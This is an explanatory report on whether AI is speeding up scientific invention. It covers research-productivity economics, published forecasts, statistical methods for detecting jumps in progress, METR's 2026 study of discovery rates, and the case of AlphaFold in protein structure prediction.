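# Signs that AI is becoming a major engine of invention

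## Stalled fields and the question of AI's role

Scientific discovery and invention are the main long-run source of rising living standards. For nearly all of history, people did the thinking behind them, with help from instruments and later computers. Artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do work that once required human thought, has begun to change that. AI systems now predict protein shapes, forecast hurricanes and prove theorems, and the companies that build them expect much more. Since the late 2010s, economists, scientists and forecasters have debated whether AI is becoming a major engine of invention or only a useful instrument in a few fields.

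If AI speeds up invention as much as optimists expect, the change would show in public records, such as the error of five-day weather forecasts or the list of unsolved problems in mathematics. Such a record is an indicator if changes in it would count for or against the claim that AI is driving invention. But an indicator means little without its history, and in many fields progress before AI was either slow or steady but increasingly expensive.

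### Research productivity

Economists split the pace of a field into two factors:

rate of progress = research productivity × effective researchers

The rate of progress is usually measured as a yearly percentage gain in something such as crop yield. Research productivity is that rate divided by the research effort. Suppose a field improves its best result by 10% a year with 1,000 researchers, and twenty years later needs 5,000 for the same 10%. A chart of the results would still show steady progress, but research productivity would have fallen to a fifth of what it was.

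In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found roughly this almost everywhere they looked. They studied products, industries and firms for which they could measure both sides of the formula. They counted effective researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so the count reflects equipment as well as people. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that doubling takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, they estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing at a steady rate.

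The crop figures are similar. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to ten-fold for cotton and wheat, to make up for falling research productivity. The number of new drugs per dollar of research has also fallen for decades, and by one measure, papers and patents have become less disruptive.

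Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment from a Washington think tank, questions why a constant percentage gain should be the benchmark. Transistors per chip rose roughly a millionfold over some forty years, so a researcher today adds far more transistors than one in 1971 did, and looks less productive only because the paper counts doublings. The claim that ideas are "harder to find" is therefore about percentage gains. Percentages still suit a comparison of the years before and after AI, because many of the old trends are straight lines when measured that way.

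*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more direct challenge. It uses data on US firms' patents, which span 46 years in an earlier version of the paper, to separate two links that aggregate figures combine. The first is from research to ideas, with patents as a proxy for ideas, and the second is from ideas to growth. Patents per unit of research input are rising, and patents are still associated with faster growth in a firm's output per worker, about as strongly as before. The part of firms' growth that patents do not account for has declined. An article in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may simply be harder to sell.

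Patents are a rough measure of ideas, and the new result doesn't overturn the chip and crop figures, but it does matter for what AI could achieve. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), another think tank, explains that if Bloom and colleagues are right, growth is limited by how much each researcher produces, and a vast supply of extra researchers would solve the problem. But if Fort and colleagues are right, AI could produce a great many good ideas while barely raising economic growth.

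### Three things called stagnation

People use the word "stagnation" for at least three conditions, and a success by AI means something different in each.

One is a plateau, a long period in which the best result in a field hardly improves despite continued effort. Theoretical particle physics comes close. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Progress after a long plateau is easy to see, and it is informative because many able people had tried and failed.

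Chips and crops, by contrast, have improved steadily for decades, but sustaining that progress has taken more and more research effort. In these fields, AI could make a large difference without speeding up progress, by letting fewer people maintain the same pace. That effect would be visible only in measures of research effort.

A field can also stall because of neglect. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but by Amodei's account it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it to edit genes. By that account, the delay came from a connection nobody had made, rather than a problem people had repeatedly failed to solve. Almost any new attention to a neglected field will bring results, so a success there is weak evidence of unusual ability. Neglect also makes it harder to show that AI caused a change, rather than more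 money, people, data or reporting.

There are several explanations for the rising cost. The simplest is that researchers made the easy discoveries first, which economists call "fishing out". Another is the burden of knowledge: each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, so scientists train longer and specialise more narrowly. A third is that institutions may fund safe projects and neglect unusual ones. Amodei points to the years in which the work behind mRNA vaccines went without support. These causes can all operate at once, and AI would not help equally with each. A system trained on most of the published literature directly eases the burden of knowledge, but it does not bring back the easy discoveries.

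Progress does not necessarily slow when ideas get harder to find. The essay *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* observes that people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. Historically, growth has accelerated over the long run.

### How AI might change the trend

AI could raise either factor in the formula. When scientists use it as a tool, it raises research productivity, usually in one field at a time. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AI can also substitute for scientists, which raises the number of effective researchers, in principle in every field.

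Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, distinguished robotics, which mostly automates existing work, from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. They thought deep learning might become a general-purpose "method of invention". Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, build on this idea by modeling research productivity as the product of four terms: posing questions, generating ideas, designing candidates or experiments, and testing. Because the terms multiply, weakness at any stage lowers overall productivity. They see the greatest potential so far in design, where there are too many possibilities for people to search and plenty of data to learn from. They expect human judgment to remain essential where data are thin. Taken literally, the model can overstate AI's effect, since it implies that a tenfold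 gain in design would raise overall productivity tenfold. If every design must wait two years for a test, testing becomes a bottleneck, a stage that AI does not speed up and that limits the pace of the whole process.

A one-time gain also wears off. With the 13-year halving time, a field whose effective researchers increased tenfold overnight and stayed at the new number would at first progress ten times as fast. (A tool that made each researcher ten times as productive would have the same effect.) But because productivity falls with each discovery rather than with time, it would also fall faster. If P is the progress made since the jump, counted in years at the old pace, the new pace is 10 × 2^(−P/13) times the old one. It drops back to the old pace when P reaches 13 × log₂10, or about 43. The field would have made those 43 years' worth of progress in about 17 years, and it would still be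 slowing down.

So even a very good tool produces something close to a one-time jump, after which the old pace returns. A lasting rise in the pace requires effort or productivity that keeps growing. Most of the dramatic forecasts depend on AI supplying that growth.

### The forecasts

In August 2021 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, named this idea the "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines PASTA as one AI system, or several together, that could do all the human activities that speed up science and technology. Computers already contributed to innovation, Karnofsky wrote, but people were still the bottleneck because their number grows slowly. He argued that systems able to do the whole job could also find cheaper ways to make more such systems, which would have more ideas and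 so repeat the process. The essay does not estimate how fast progress would be.

Amodei did offer one, for biology: the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That period begins once there is "powerful AI", meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei means a virtual biologist who designs and directs experiments, rather than a better way of analysing data. The case for a tenfold speed-up is that about one major discovery a year, often a new method of measuring or editing living things, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, often on small budgets and years later than they could have, which suggests that the main shortage is of talent. Many of the discoveries do not depend on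 one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel. Amodei is very sceptical of a hundredfold speed-up, because cells grow at their own rate and some experiments have to follow others.

The forecast is an informed guess, as Amodei acknowledges in the essay, and his company sells the technology. It is also conditional on powerful AI, which he still placed in the future, possibly one or two years off, in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Results from 2025 and most of 2026 can therefore bear on his reasoning but cannot settle the forecast.

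*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the most explicit calculation. It estimates that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. It puts the growth of AI research effort at about 25-fold a year, because running a model of given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year and the stock of computing power grows about 2.5-fold. This has little effect on total research effort while AI's share is small, but the total grows much faster once AI's share matches the human share. The model allows for ideas becoming harder to find and for "stepping on toes", the waste that comes from adding researchers in parallel. With both included, making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise about 600-fold. In the paper's conservative scenario, it rises ten-millionfold.

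The argument is weakest on whether thinking can stand in for laboratories, equipment and waiting, since the growth figures have room to spare. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase in effort another tenfold, a margin they assume rather than derive. They also argue that because progress is an average across fields, a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine stood still, which may be true, though patients would not notice the gains.

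Agrawal and colleagues contrast Amodei's forecast with a much lower one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity (how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. Acemoglu's estimate excludes any change in how science works because he considered large advances of that kind unlikely within the decade.

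### The starting point in 2025

In the spring of 2025, sceptics could point out that language models had not made a new discovery by connecting known facts. On 3 April, three weeks after the "century in a decade" paper, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel raised this with two guests, the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Patel said the models had absorbed more or less everything people had written on the internet, and that a person who knew that much would surely notice connections. He gave the example of someone who found a migraine treatment by noticing that magnesium deficiency has effects in the brain resembling a migraine. He asked why the models could not "make a single new discovery like this".

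Neither guest answered with a counterexample. Alexander replied that people also miss most such connections. Few English speakers notice that "happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share a root until they see it in a dictionary. The number of possible pairings is enormous, and discovery depends on a good sense of which to try. Kokotajlo said that developers had mostly not built systems or trained models to find such connections. Patel granted that a system that did learn to use all that knowledge would have an advantage no human could match.

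The remark was an interviewer's challenge, not a survey, and it concerned general-purpose language models rather than specialised systems like AlphaFold. Within those limits, it is a useful baseline for judging later developments.

### What the claim predicts

If AI has become a major engine of invention in the strong sense, many fields should advance, including some with little in common. Their rate of progress should rise, with further results arriving after the first burst, and each result should take less effort. Effort is hard to compare, however, because AI systems are themselves a form of research effort. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, progress explodes even as the return on each unit of effort keeps falling, because the units become so plentiful. The fair comparison is therefore between the full cost of a result, including computing, and what the same result would have cost before.

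In a weak version, a few fields, mainly those with abundant data or answers that a computer can check, would jump ahead of the old trend and then return to the old pace. Those fields would still benefit from the jump.

Early on, the two versions look much alike. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A run of proofs and algorithms therefore fits either version. Results from fields that depend on growing cells, making materials or following patients are better evidence for telling them apart.

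## How a jump is told apart from ordinary progress

To claim that AI has sped up a field is to claim that the field's record broke from its past trend and that AI caused the break. A record can also jump because of a large prize or a new way of counting results, and AI can do much of the work in a field that keeps moving at its old pace. The first step is therefore to detect a break, and the second is to show that AI caused it.

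### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology, as a guide to whether AI itself might advance in one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the procedure. The researchers chose a measure with a usable history, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean of seeds in a day. For each new data point they estimated the past rate of progress, normally as a straight line or as steady percentage growth. They took that rate from the first and last points of whatever period they judged relevant, instead of fitting a line through all the points. Dividing the new gain by the old rate turns it into years, and the last step is to subtract the years that really passed:

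discontinuity = (gain ÷ past yearly rate) − years elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts, a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years after the last data point, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and those of more than 100 years large.

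Measuring jumps in years lets researchers compare things as different as ships and explosives, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. If progress had recently picked up to 10 units a year, and the researchers took that as the past rate, the same jump to 800 would be worth only 15 years. For land speed records, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020) reports no jump of more than ten years against a single straight line through all the records, but four jumps of 12 to 25 years if the history is split into several straight lines.

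The assumed shape of the trend can matter even more. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in the size of British warships. But warships had been growing along a curve that steepened towards a vertical line in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

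A researcher at AI Impacts also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and the group called those that did robust discontinuities. This filter is sensible because a point that misses a line through sparse or erratic data is not very surprising, however many years of progress the formula gives. But it rests on one person's judgment.

Stalled fields cause a different problem, because the result depends on which period sets the past rate. Suppose a record climbed by 2 units a year until it reached 600 in 1980, then stopped until someone took it to 640 in 2026. At the pre-1980 rate, 40 units is 20 years of progress, and 46 years have passed, so there is no discontinuity. AI Impacts accepts that its method counts no jump when a century without progress is followed by a century's worth of progress at once. If the baseline is instead the flat period, the past rate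 is zero and the formula divides by zero. If the record had risen by one unit between 1980 and 2025, the same 40-unit gain would equal about 1,800 years of progress.

None of these numbers is much use. For a plateau, it is better to report how long the record stood, how hard people tried to beat it, and how far it moved. The number of years is more informative for fields that were advancing steadily.

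### How often large jumps happen

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) covers 37 technological trends, though the group's results page gives the number as 38. Ten events produced robust jumps of more than 100 years, and five more produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for the departures to mean much.

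One of the ten large jumps came in superconductors, materials that carry electricity with no resistance below a certain temperature. Physicists discovered the first in 1911, and it worked only below about 4 kelvin, or four degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years the record rose to just under 30 kelvin, which physicists took to be roughly the theoretical limit. In 1986 a ceramic reached 35 kelvin, and a year later a related one reached 93. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the earlier pace at 0.41 kelvin a year, so the 58-kelvin gain equaled about 141 years of progress at that pace. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a 140-year discontinuity. The 1986 ceramic was the conceptual surprise, but it was a discontinuity of only 26 years, and Grace did not count it as robust.

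The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the whole way. That flight was about four times as fast as the best liner. An AI system could similarly improve steadily for years at a kind of problem without solving any that matter, then solve many within months.

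A jump also needn't be useful. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. And an important invention may not cause a jump even in the most obvious measure of its effect. AI Impacts found no discontinuity from penicillin in US syphilis deaths.

About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. That is much too high an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers started from some ninety suggestions of things that might have jumped. They describe it as an upper bound at best. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to reduce this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had not been thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity, 12 of them big, and that 13 more might have. Sempere then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, and rounded this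 to about 10%. For a technology that has such a jump at all, Sempere put the chance at perhaps 1% a year.

One person made these judgments quickly, mostly from reading encyclopedia entries, and Sempere suspected that an enthusiast for the subject would see too many jumps. The list also favors fairly successful technologies, so even the 10% may be high for technologies in general.

The two sources agree on roughly one large, robust jump per thousand trends per year. At that rate, someone who watched 100 unrelated records for two years would expect about 0.2 such jumps, so three or four would be remarkable. Both rates draw on long histories, and the modern rate may be higher. The comparison only works if the observer chose the records before knowing which ones had moved. A list of fields in which AI has had a success has the same selection bias as AI Impacts' ninety suggestions.

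### Steps and slope changes

The formula measures the size of a jump but not what happens next. A record that runs 10, 12, 14, 30, 32, 34 shows a step, because it jumped once and then went back to gaining 2 a year. A record that runs 10, 12, 14, 20, 26, 32 shows a change in slope, because its yearly gain tripled from 2 to 6. The second pattern matters more for judging whether AI is a lasting engine of invention, but it takes several points to recognise.

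In public health there is a standard way to estimate both effects, known as interrupted time series analysis. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places. With time t counted from the date of the change, their equation becomes

outcome = a + b × t + c × X + d × t × X

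where X is 0 before the change and 1 afterwards. The old slope is b, the size of the step is c, and d is the change in slope. The Italian analysts expected a step, because the short-term effects of smoke on the heart wear off quickly, and they found that hospital admissions for acute coronary events fell by about 11%.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues say analysts should decide what shape of change to expect before they look at the outcome. An analyst who tries a step, a slope change and a delayed slope change in turn is likely to fit one of them to random variation. They also warn that other events around the time of the change can affect the outcome. For example, Italian hospitals had been introducing a new test for coronary events since 2000, which could have affected the number of events they recorded.

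This method suits AI less well than it suits a smoking ban, because AI has no single starting date. Researchers adopted it gradually, and the systems improved every few months. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) describes the classic statistical test for a break in a trend, which assumes that the date of the break is known.

Another approach is to compare how well different kinds of curve predict later progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds to the test scores of AI models and checked each against later scores that had been held back. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The study measured test scores rather than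 discoveries, and those three measures come from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

Jumps often coincide with changes in the pace of progress. Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had at some point changed pace sharply, and in 14 of those a change of pace coincided with a jump. For example, the superconductor temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year after 1987, about fourteen times the old rate. This suggests that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking, and it rests on the same hand-picked trends.

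There is a reason to expect AI to behave differently. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare the possible improvements in a field to apples on a tree. Humans can reach every apple, slowly. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with little human help, picks faster but only reaches apples up to a certain height. If λ is the share within its reach, the share left on the tree is

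λ × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − λ) × e^(−human effort)

where each kind of effort is spending multiplied by how quickly that spending finds apples. Agent effort appears only in the first term, so no amount of it touches the high apples. Say that people remove 5% of the remaining apples each year, and that an agent arrives which can reach 40% of them. Once it has cleared those, 60% are left, a reduction that would have taken people about ten years. From then on progress depends on people again, at 5% a year. The agent has moved the field ten years ahead without changing its pace.

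A new AI model with a longer reach starts the process again. If developers release one every few months, the steps may be so close together that the record looks like a lasting change of slope for as long as each model reaches higher than the last. Cunningham and Shetty make this point, and add that human discoveries can bring new apples within an agent's reach, an effect their model leaves out. Their model also assumes that people have no trouble continuing to the top, which the earlier evidence on falling research productivity gives some reason to doubt.

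### A search for faster discovery

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the note *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* They gathered all the public data they could find on the pace of discovery in software security, mathematics and algorithms, and looked only for changes in slope. They marked January 2026 as the point from which AI's effects might become visible. They focused mainly on the total number of discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI, because the total also reflects AI's help to human researchers.

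They reached three main conclusions, which they call very loose. The discovery of software security flaws had accelerated sharply. Progress in mathematics had accelerated somewhat, though this was harder to measure. Optimisation, the search for more efficient algorithms, had not accelerated dramatically, at least as of August, before that autumn's advance in matrix multiplication.

Using one date for every field stops an analyst from picking the most flattering month for each chart, but this safeguard is weaker than the rule in public health. Cunningham and Rush published the date when about seven months of the data already existed, and seven months is a short time in which to tell a step from a change in slope. AI agents also collected and analyzed all the data, and the two researchers say mistakes probably remain despite their checks.

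They suggest four reasons why the fields might differ. AI may be better at some kinds of discovery. People may have spent far more on running AI in one field than another. Companies may keep some advances secret, which seems most likely for algorithms that make their own AI cheaper. Or the data may be better in the fields that appear to have sped up. Only the first is a difference in what AI can do, so the ranking of the three fields is poor evidence about where AI is most inventive. The method also counts every discovery, not just those made with AI, so a rise could have other causes.

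### Testing whether AI was the cause

Suppose a field keeps a public list of solved problems. People added 20 solutions a year through 2025 and 40 in 2026, the year a capable AI tool became available. Eight tests help show whether the tool caused the doubling.

Timing is the easiest to check. If the tool came out in April 2026 and the monthly count rose from about two to about four in May, the dates fit. But if the yearly counts since 2023 were 20, 26, 33 and 40, most of the rise came before the tool. A rise can also come too soon after a tool's release to be caused by it. If each solution takes two years of laboratory work, a tool released in April cannot explain a rise in May. METR's data include a puzzle of this kind. Solutions to one list of mathematical problems seem to have increased in 2024, for reasons that Cunningham and Rush could not explain.

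Another measure is the share of results that credit AI. If the total rises from 20 solutions to 40 and 18 of the 40 credit AI, AI could account for nearly all of the increase. If only three do, either something else produced at least 17 of the extra 20 or people used AI without mentioning it. In software security, METR found that AI credits covered most of the rise for some programs and little of it for others. Some of those credits name only the finder's employer, an AI security company, not the method. Credits can also overstate AI's effect. If the total had risen only from 20 to 22, with 18 solutions crediting AI, AI would mostly have been solving problems that people would have solved anyway.

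A comparison field helps to separate AI's effect from causes that affect every field, such as a general rise in funding. If one field went from 20 solutions a year to 40 after adopting AI, while a neighbouring field that did not use AI went from 50 to 75, the first field would on that evidence have reached 30 without the tool. AI can then account for only ten of the extra 20. If the neighbour stayed at 50, the whole doubling still needs explaining. *Are We in Control?*, a simulation study of such designs, notes that researchers generally trust them more than a trend from a single series, because the second series provides real-world evidence of what would have happened otherwise. By 2026, however, it is hard to find a field that AI has not touched. The comparison would also overstate AI's effect if ten of the neighbour's best people had left to work with the new tool, since their old field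 would slow down as the new one sped up. Where laboratories adopt a tool at different times, comparing early and late adopters may work better.

Effort matters because output can double while research productivity falls. Suppose 100 scientists produced the 20 solutions in 2025 with hardly any computing, and in 2026, 120 scientists also spent $36 million running AI. If a scientist costs $200,000 a year, that money would have paid for another 180 scientists, so total effort tripled.

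| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions | 20 | 40 |
| Scientists | 100 | 120 |
| Computing, in scientists' pay | 0 | 180 |
| Total effort | 100 | 300 |
| Solutions per scientist | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Solutions per unit of effort | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Each scientist now produces two-thirds more, but research productivity, which counts all the effort, has dropped by a third. At the old rate, 300 scientists would have solved 60 problems. The doubling is still real, and AI contributed to it. The field may have had no way to find 180 more trained people, while it could buy computing at once. In this case, though, AI sped up the field by adding effort, and the faster pace will last only as long as somebody pays for that effort.

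Measures of effort can mislead even without AI. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, looked at authors who had posted papers online before 2020. Their yearly output has risen steeply if each co-author gets credit for a whole paper, but it is roughly flat if co-authors split the credit, because teams have grown.

Announcements of AI successes often omit how many problems the system tried. A company that reports 12 solutions after 15 attempts has a tool that can solve most problems of that kind. If it made 1,200 attempts, its success rate is 1%, and the 12 may be problems that nobody had bothered with. A low rate can still be worthwhile. At $50 an attempt, the 1,200 attempts cost $60,000, or $5,000 per solution, which is cheap if a computer can tell right answers from wrong ones. But if the system claims success 600 times and a specialist needs a day to check each claim,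 every true solution takes 50 days of expert time. Using lists drawn up before the AI attempts began, such as the older lists of open problems that METR used, partly fixes the omission, because the unsolved problems stay on the list.

The count also needs outside checking. Of the 40 solutions in 2026, independent experts might find that six are wrong and four were already in the literature, which leaves 30. They would have to check the earlier years too. If 18 of the usual 20 hold up, the number of solutions has grown by two-thirds rather than doubled. The checking needed depends on the field. A formal proof is written so that a computer can verify every step, so people only have to judge whether the result is new and whether the formal statement matches the original question. A new material or drug has to work in another laboratory.

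Whether a jump lasts shows if the tool has sped up the field or only cleared a backlog. If the yearly count goes 40, 23, 20 after the tool arrives, the tool solved the problems within its reach and the field returned to its usual pace of about 20 a year. The field would still have gained about 23 extra solutions over the three years. A run of 40, 44, 47 is better evidence of a lasting change, but it matters whether the later solutions came from the original tool or from newer, stronger ones. If they came from newer ones, the pace depends on AI continuing to improve.

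The last test is whether others use the results. Suppose other researchers or companies had built on 10 of the 20 solutions from a typical earlier year within two years, but on only 8 of the 40 from 2026. The field would have doubled its output but produced slightly fewer solutions that others used. METR made a related comparison in software security and found that the number of flaws attackers are known to have exploited grew much more slowly than the number reported. Attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after it is reported, so the gap may partly close. In most fields, others take time to build on new work, so it is still too early to apply this test to much of what AI produced in 2026.

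## Protein structure prediction

Proteins carry out most of the functions of living cells, and what they can do depends largely on their shape. Each protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, of 20 standard kinds, that folds into a particular three-dimensional structure. Biologists can find the order of the amino acids cheaply because DNA encodes it, but the shape is much harder to find. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, put the cost of determining a single structure in the laboratory at around $100,000 or more, and the time at months to years. Databases now hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences, but experiments have established the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of them.

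For more than fifty years, researchers have wanted to calculate a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. They cannot try every possibility, since a chain of only 100 amino acids could take about 10^47 shapes.

### A blind contest

The record of progress on this problem is unusually trustworthy because of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose structures laboratories are about to solve or have not yet published, and release only their sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, without knowing which team made which prediction. In the 2020 round, 97 groups submitted more than 67,000 predictions, according to the organisers' overview, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction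 (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

No team can look up the answers or pick its problems after seeing which ones it got right. Every team gets the same list of targets, so success rates are calculated over the same total.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages. A random model scores 20 to 30, and a score above about 50 usually means that the overall fold is right. Assessors treat a prediction that scores 90 as roughly as accurate as an experimental structure, because experiments have errors too.

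Some targets resemble proteins with known structures, so a team can copy much of the answer. The hard targets have no detectable relative with a known structure, so they are a better test of prediction.

### The plateau and the jump

Scores rose quickly in the first few contests, from a very low base, and then hardly moved. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed that year, describes about ten years of almost complete stagnation on hard targets, ending in the early 2010s. Hill and Stein report that the winning average rarely exceeded 40 through 2016. They describe this as an average over all targets, but it fits the hard targets better, since Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* puts the overall median at around 60 from 2002.

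The first rise began before AlphaFold and drew on evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together. For years, only about 20% of the contacts predicted this way were correct. Better statistical methods raised the figure to 47% in 2016, and deep neural networks raised it to 70% in 2018, according to the overview of the 2018 contest by Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019).

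DeepMind's AlphaFold won the 2018 contest with an average score of nearly 60. AlQuraishi put its gain at about 1.8 times the recent average for one contest, and noted that academic groups had made a gain of similar size in 2016 but received little press coverage. In 2020 DeepMind entered a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, which had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest targets. Other groups did better on only four targets. AlQuraishi reports in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that the organisers found that year's targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy targets do not explain the result.

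If the best score on hard targets was about 20 in 1994 (no better than a random model), 40 in 2016, 60 in 2018 and 87 in 2020, then how large a discontinuity the 27-point gain in 2020 represents depends heavily on the baseline. These scores mix averages and medians, so only their rough sizes are meaningful.

| Period that sets the past rate | Points a year | 2020 jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 10 | under 1 year |
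| 1994–2018 | 1.7 | 14 years |
| 1994–2016 | 0.9 | 28 years |
| The flat decade | about 0 | undefined |

The lowest error achieved, measured as 100 minus the score, fell from 80 to 40 between 1994 and 2018, and then to 13 by 2020. If error had kept halving every 24 years, the drop from 40 to 13 would have taken about 37 years.

The 2016–2018 baseline is the least suitable for judging AI's effect, because AlphaFold set that pace. It makes more sense to combine the gains of 2018 and 2020. Scores rose from 40 to 87 between 2016 and 2020, which would have taken about 48 years at the 1994–2016 rate. That comparison probably overstates AI's effect, since better statistics had already sped up progress in 2016. AlQuraishi's expectations provide a check that doesn't need a baseline. After the 2018 contest, he did not expect scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s, so by his reckoning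 AlphaFold 2 arrived seven or eight years early.

The other entrants serve as a comparison group because they had the same targets and much the same public data. By 2020 they had surpassed AlphaFold's 2018 performance but were still far behind AlphaFold 2, so general improvement in the field can explain only part of the jump. The effect of DeepMind's money and staff is harder to separate from that of its ideas. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of the company's 2018 improvement came from simple ideas and half from sophisticated engineering, which required a team able to try many designs quickly.

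### What AlphaFold 2 did differently

Earlier systems worked in separate stages. They lined up related sequences from many species, computed statistics about pairs of positions, and used these to predict which pairs were close together in the folded protein. Another program then looked for a shape that fit those predictions. The 2018 AlphaFold improved on this by predicting a range of likely distances for each pair, instead of only whether the pair was close.

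AlphaFold 2 works directly on the aligned sequences. Its network passes information back and forth between them and a map of how the amino acids relate in space, so a better guess about the shape helps the network identify which evolutionary clues matter. DeepMind also trained the whole system together, so an error in the final three-dimensional structure led to adjustments at every stage. In older systems, each stage could do its own task well and still produce distances that no real object could have.

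The training depended on decades of other people's work. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, has collected experimental structures since the early 1970s, and since the 1990s researchers have had to deposit their structures there to publish. It now holds structures for about 130,000 unique proteins, which at $100,000 each represent some $13 billion of laboratory work. Cheap DNA sequencing supplied the related sequences. Few fields have an archive this large in which nearly every entry is a checked answer to the same question.

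### Did better prediction lead to more discovery?

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code and 365,000 predicted structures, and a year later it published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Hill and Stein counted the experimentally solved structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank up to early 2024 and found almost no change in the rate. Leading journals also kept publishing these structures at about the same pace.

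Researchers did change how they solve structures. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out its structure from the resulting pattern, which is much easier if they can start from a similar structure. By the end of the study, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the reported starting structures for proteins with no known relative. But researchers must still grow the crystal and take it to a specialised X-ray facility, which may be why making the final step easier has not raised the total number of structures solved.

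Biologists also have good reasons to keep experimenting. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 proteins in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to give a protein's default shape, but biologists may need the shape it takes when a drug or another protein is attached.

Hill and Stein looked for effects on other research by comparing two groups among about 547,000 well-catalogued proteins. Roughly 8% already had an experimental structure, so a prediction added little. The rest gained a structure for the first time. After the release, the number of papers about this second group rose by 16 to 25% relative to the first group, and by 35 to 40% by 2024, excluding papers that reported structures. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Papers about the newly predicted proteins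 were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the view that it caused the increase.

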